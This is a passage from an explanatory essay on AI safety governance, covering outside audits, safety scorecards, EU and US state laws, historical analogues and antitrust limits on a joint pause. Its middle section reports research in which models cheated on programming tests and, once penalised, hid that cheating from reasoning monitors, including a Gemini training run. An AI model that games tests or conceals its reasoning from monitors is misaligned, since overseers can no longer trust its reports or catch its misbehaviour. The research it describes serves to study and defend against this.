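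METR had seen examples, left out of the public report by Anthropic, that suggested the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders see confidential material, but METR can't stop a company from releasing a model. It has also tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which gave it access to models and free use of them, so it depends partly on their goodwill. It was still willing to publish a harsh review.

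Other groups score companies on public evidence. In its two AI Safety Index reports of 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave no company better than a C+ overall, and none better than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their promises to the US government. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was little more than half. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights from theft. These scores depend on what companies disclose, so they measure openness more than adoption of safety practices. A company with excellent but secret security could receive a zero.

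Outside checks also seem rare in the research that companies rely on for their safety claims. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. With such a small sample, the true share of papers citing one could be as high as 28 percent. Navaie coded all the papers alone and was proposing rules that would require independent checks, so a larger study with a second coder would be more convincing.

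### What became compulsory

Three laws now cover the most advanced models, including the EU's AI Act. A voluntary EU code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet the act's safety duties. Companies that don't sign the code must still obey the act and show compliance in another way. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

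| | EU AI Act and its code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Assess and reduce severe risks; under the code, write a framework and send it to the EU's AI Office | Publish a framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days under the code | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
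| Who enforces it | The European Commission, through the AI Office | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with a new office to oversee developers |
| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in early December 2026 | Duties since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

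SB 53 made the largest change to voluntary frameworks, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can now be fined. The company still writes the framework, so the risk of a fine gives it a reason to promise less. It can also change its promises if it publishes the new version and explains why, so SB 53 would not have prevented a change like the one Anthropic made in February.

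In May, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy separate from its older Preparedness Framework, to show how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU code. According to the new policy, the Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond the law, and can use different definitions of catastrophic risk. Keeping the two separate may make it easier for OpenAI to experiment with new safeguards, but also to withdraw them without breaking the law.

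The EU could fine a company with $10 billion in annual revenue up to $300 million, while California could fine it at most $1 million for one violation, or 0.01 percent of its revenue. The Californian fine alone would hardly deter a company of that size, but a finding that it had broken its own safety policy might worry its customers and investors much more.

Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, supports both state laws and a similar bill in Illinois, and wants Congress to set national rules for the few companies at the frontier. He acknowledges that these companies now "largely set their own rules". OpenAI had declined to endorse some of the Californian bills it now supports, and he attributes the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. He also wants companies to be required to warn any organisation whose systems their models break into. Like DNA companies that already screen their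 orders, OpenAI has an interest in rules that also bind its rivals, but this doesn't make the proposals bad.

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

One safety norm has spread largely through papers. Many recent models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If a model writes that it will fake a test result, a person or another program can catch it. Developers are tempted to penalise such statements in training, but the penalty applies to what the model writes, so the model can avoid it by cheating less or by cheating without writing about it.

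In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks, in which it sometimes cheated to pass tests instead of solving the problem. A second model caught much more of the cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. When the team penalised the first model for reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, it often kept cheating but learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning. The team recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning, even if this means tolerating some bad behaviour that such training could suppress.

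That July, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, made a broader appeal in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They asked developers to measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning and to consider this when deciding how to train it. They also warned that the reasoning might become less readable for other reasons, for example if future models reason without words.

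Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, but in October 2026 it described an accidental breach of this practice in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61 percent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working much better than it was. Google cited the case as an example of why it avoids such penalties.

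The norm has an advantage over a promise to pause, because a developer that follows it keeps a useful tool for monitoring its own models. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now tests how easy its models are to monitor, during training and before release. But outsiders can't see how companies train their models, so the adoption rate is unknown. Google's mistake shows that a company can accept the norm and still break it through the kind of training system error that no paper can prevent.

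### Do the earlier cases apply to AI?

Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* cites Paul Berg's observation that most of the biologists who paused their work in 1974 worked in public institutions, where they could meet and speak freely. Quartz contrasts this with AI, where most scientists work for private companies. The NIH could also make the Asilomar recommendations a condition of its grants, but no public funder pays for enough of the work on leading AI models to do the same.

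Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compared AI with four earlier technologies:

- Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons partly by controlling uranium and watching for test explosions. The finished product in AI is a set of files, which are much easier to copy and hide.
- The internet's designers could govern it through open standards partly because it posed no obvious danger to life at first. People have worried about dangerous AI from the beginning.
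- American export controls on encryption hurt the country's software companies and damaged trust in the government, but determined users still obtained strong encryption. Rules that depend on stopping the spread of AI software could fail in the same way.
- The 1974 halt to some genetic experiments worked because a fairly small community agreed about the risks. Scientists disagreed more about editing human embryos, and AI researchers have no such consensus either.

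Vermeer concluded that no single comparison fits. Governments could borrow from nuclear controls if dangerous AI remains expensive and needs equipment they can monitor. If it becomes cheap, the history of genetic engineering is more useful. Both may be relevant, since the newest models are very expensive to build but downloadable ones keep improving.

Vermeer also thought a moratorium was unlikely to succeed without agreement about the risks, though a shocking incident might change that. The Hugging Face break-in partly tested this idea. OpenAI paused some of its work and asked for stricter laws, but the industry as a whole did not pause. The incident may not have been frightening enough, or competition may be a bigger obstacle than disagreement about the danger.

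Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, are more willing to draw lessons from history, but they dispute the usual lesson of Asilomar. They argue that voluntary moratoriums have rarely, if ever, been enough, especially after a technology leaves the laboratory. They point to the citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which called for stricter oversight of recombinant DNA than NIH required. The city still became a centre of the biotechnology industry. On this view, the leading AI companies are repeating Asilomar's voluntary restraint, which was never sufficient by itself.

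American courts largely refused to accept lie detector results, but this had little influence on employers outside the federal government, who were giving more than a million tests a year by the early 1980s. Similarly, a strict safety framework at OpenAI or Anthropic does not restrict a developer that has none.

Biologists also published their experiments, so rivals could notice a violation, whereas AI companies keep most details of training to themselves. Hiding results may not even slow competitors. Aidinoff and Kaiser report that Soviet physicists noticed when American papers on fission stopped appearing, took this as confirmation of their suspicions and pressed their government to act. An AI company that suddenly stopped discussing a promising method might give its rivals a similar clue.

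These differences weaken the comparison with grant conditions, but norms can still spread among companies in other ways. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, which should make it easier for them to agree and for outsiders to watch them. In the DNA synthesis industry, five companies with about 80 percent of the world's capacity were able to agree on how to screen orders. But as in that industry, the firms outside the group may be the least careful. Three of the six Seoul signatories without a framework (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu) are Chinese, and American customers or regulators may have little influence over them.

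Customers could refuse to buy from a company without a credible framework. Businesses that use AI agents should care about alignment and monitoring, because an agent that ignores its limits could damage their own systems. This gives them a more direct interest in safety than buyers of synthetic DNA have. They have less reason to pay for safeguards that stop other customers from building a biological weapon, since the harm would fall mostly on people outside the transaction.

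Governments could also buy only from companies that pass independent safety tests, much as federally funded scientists will have to buy DNA from verified suppliers. But government purchasing can support a safety norm only if officials want the precaution, and they may want fewer restrictions instead. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

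### Competition law and a joint slowdown

Companies could avoid the disadvantage of pausing alone by agreeing to pause together. At a staff meeting in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui. This is legally risky because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce.

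On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for an exemption.

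Several executives supporting the same idea in public is weak evidence of a secret agreement, and the companies were still releasing new models. But the suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, since lawyers may advise executives to avoid the subject. The legal risk is probably lower for sharing a method of monitoring models than for jointly delaying a new model, because companies that share a method can still compete on price and quality, while a joint delay withholds something their customers want.

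An antitrust exemption would reduce this risk, but could also give companies cover to delay products or keep prices high. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies exchange safety information, though it might not protect them from private lawsuits like this one. OpenAI has called for collective action by the leading companies, combined with government measures to change their incentives. A law requiring every company to meet the same standard before training a more capable model would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another.
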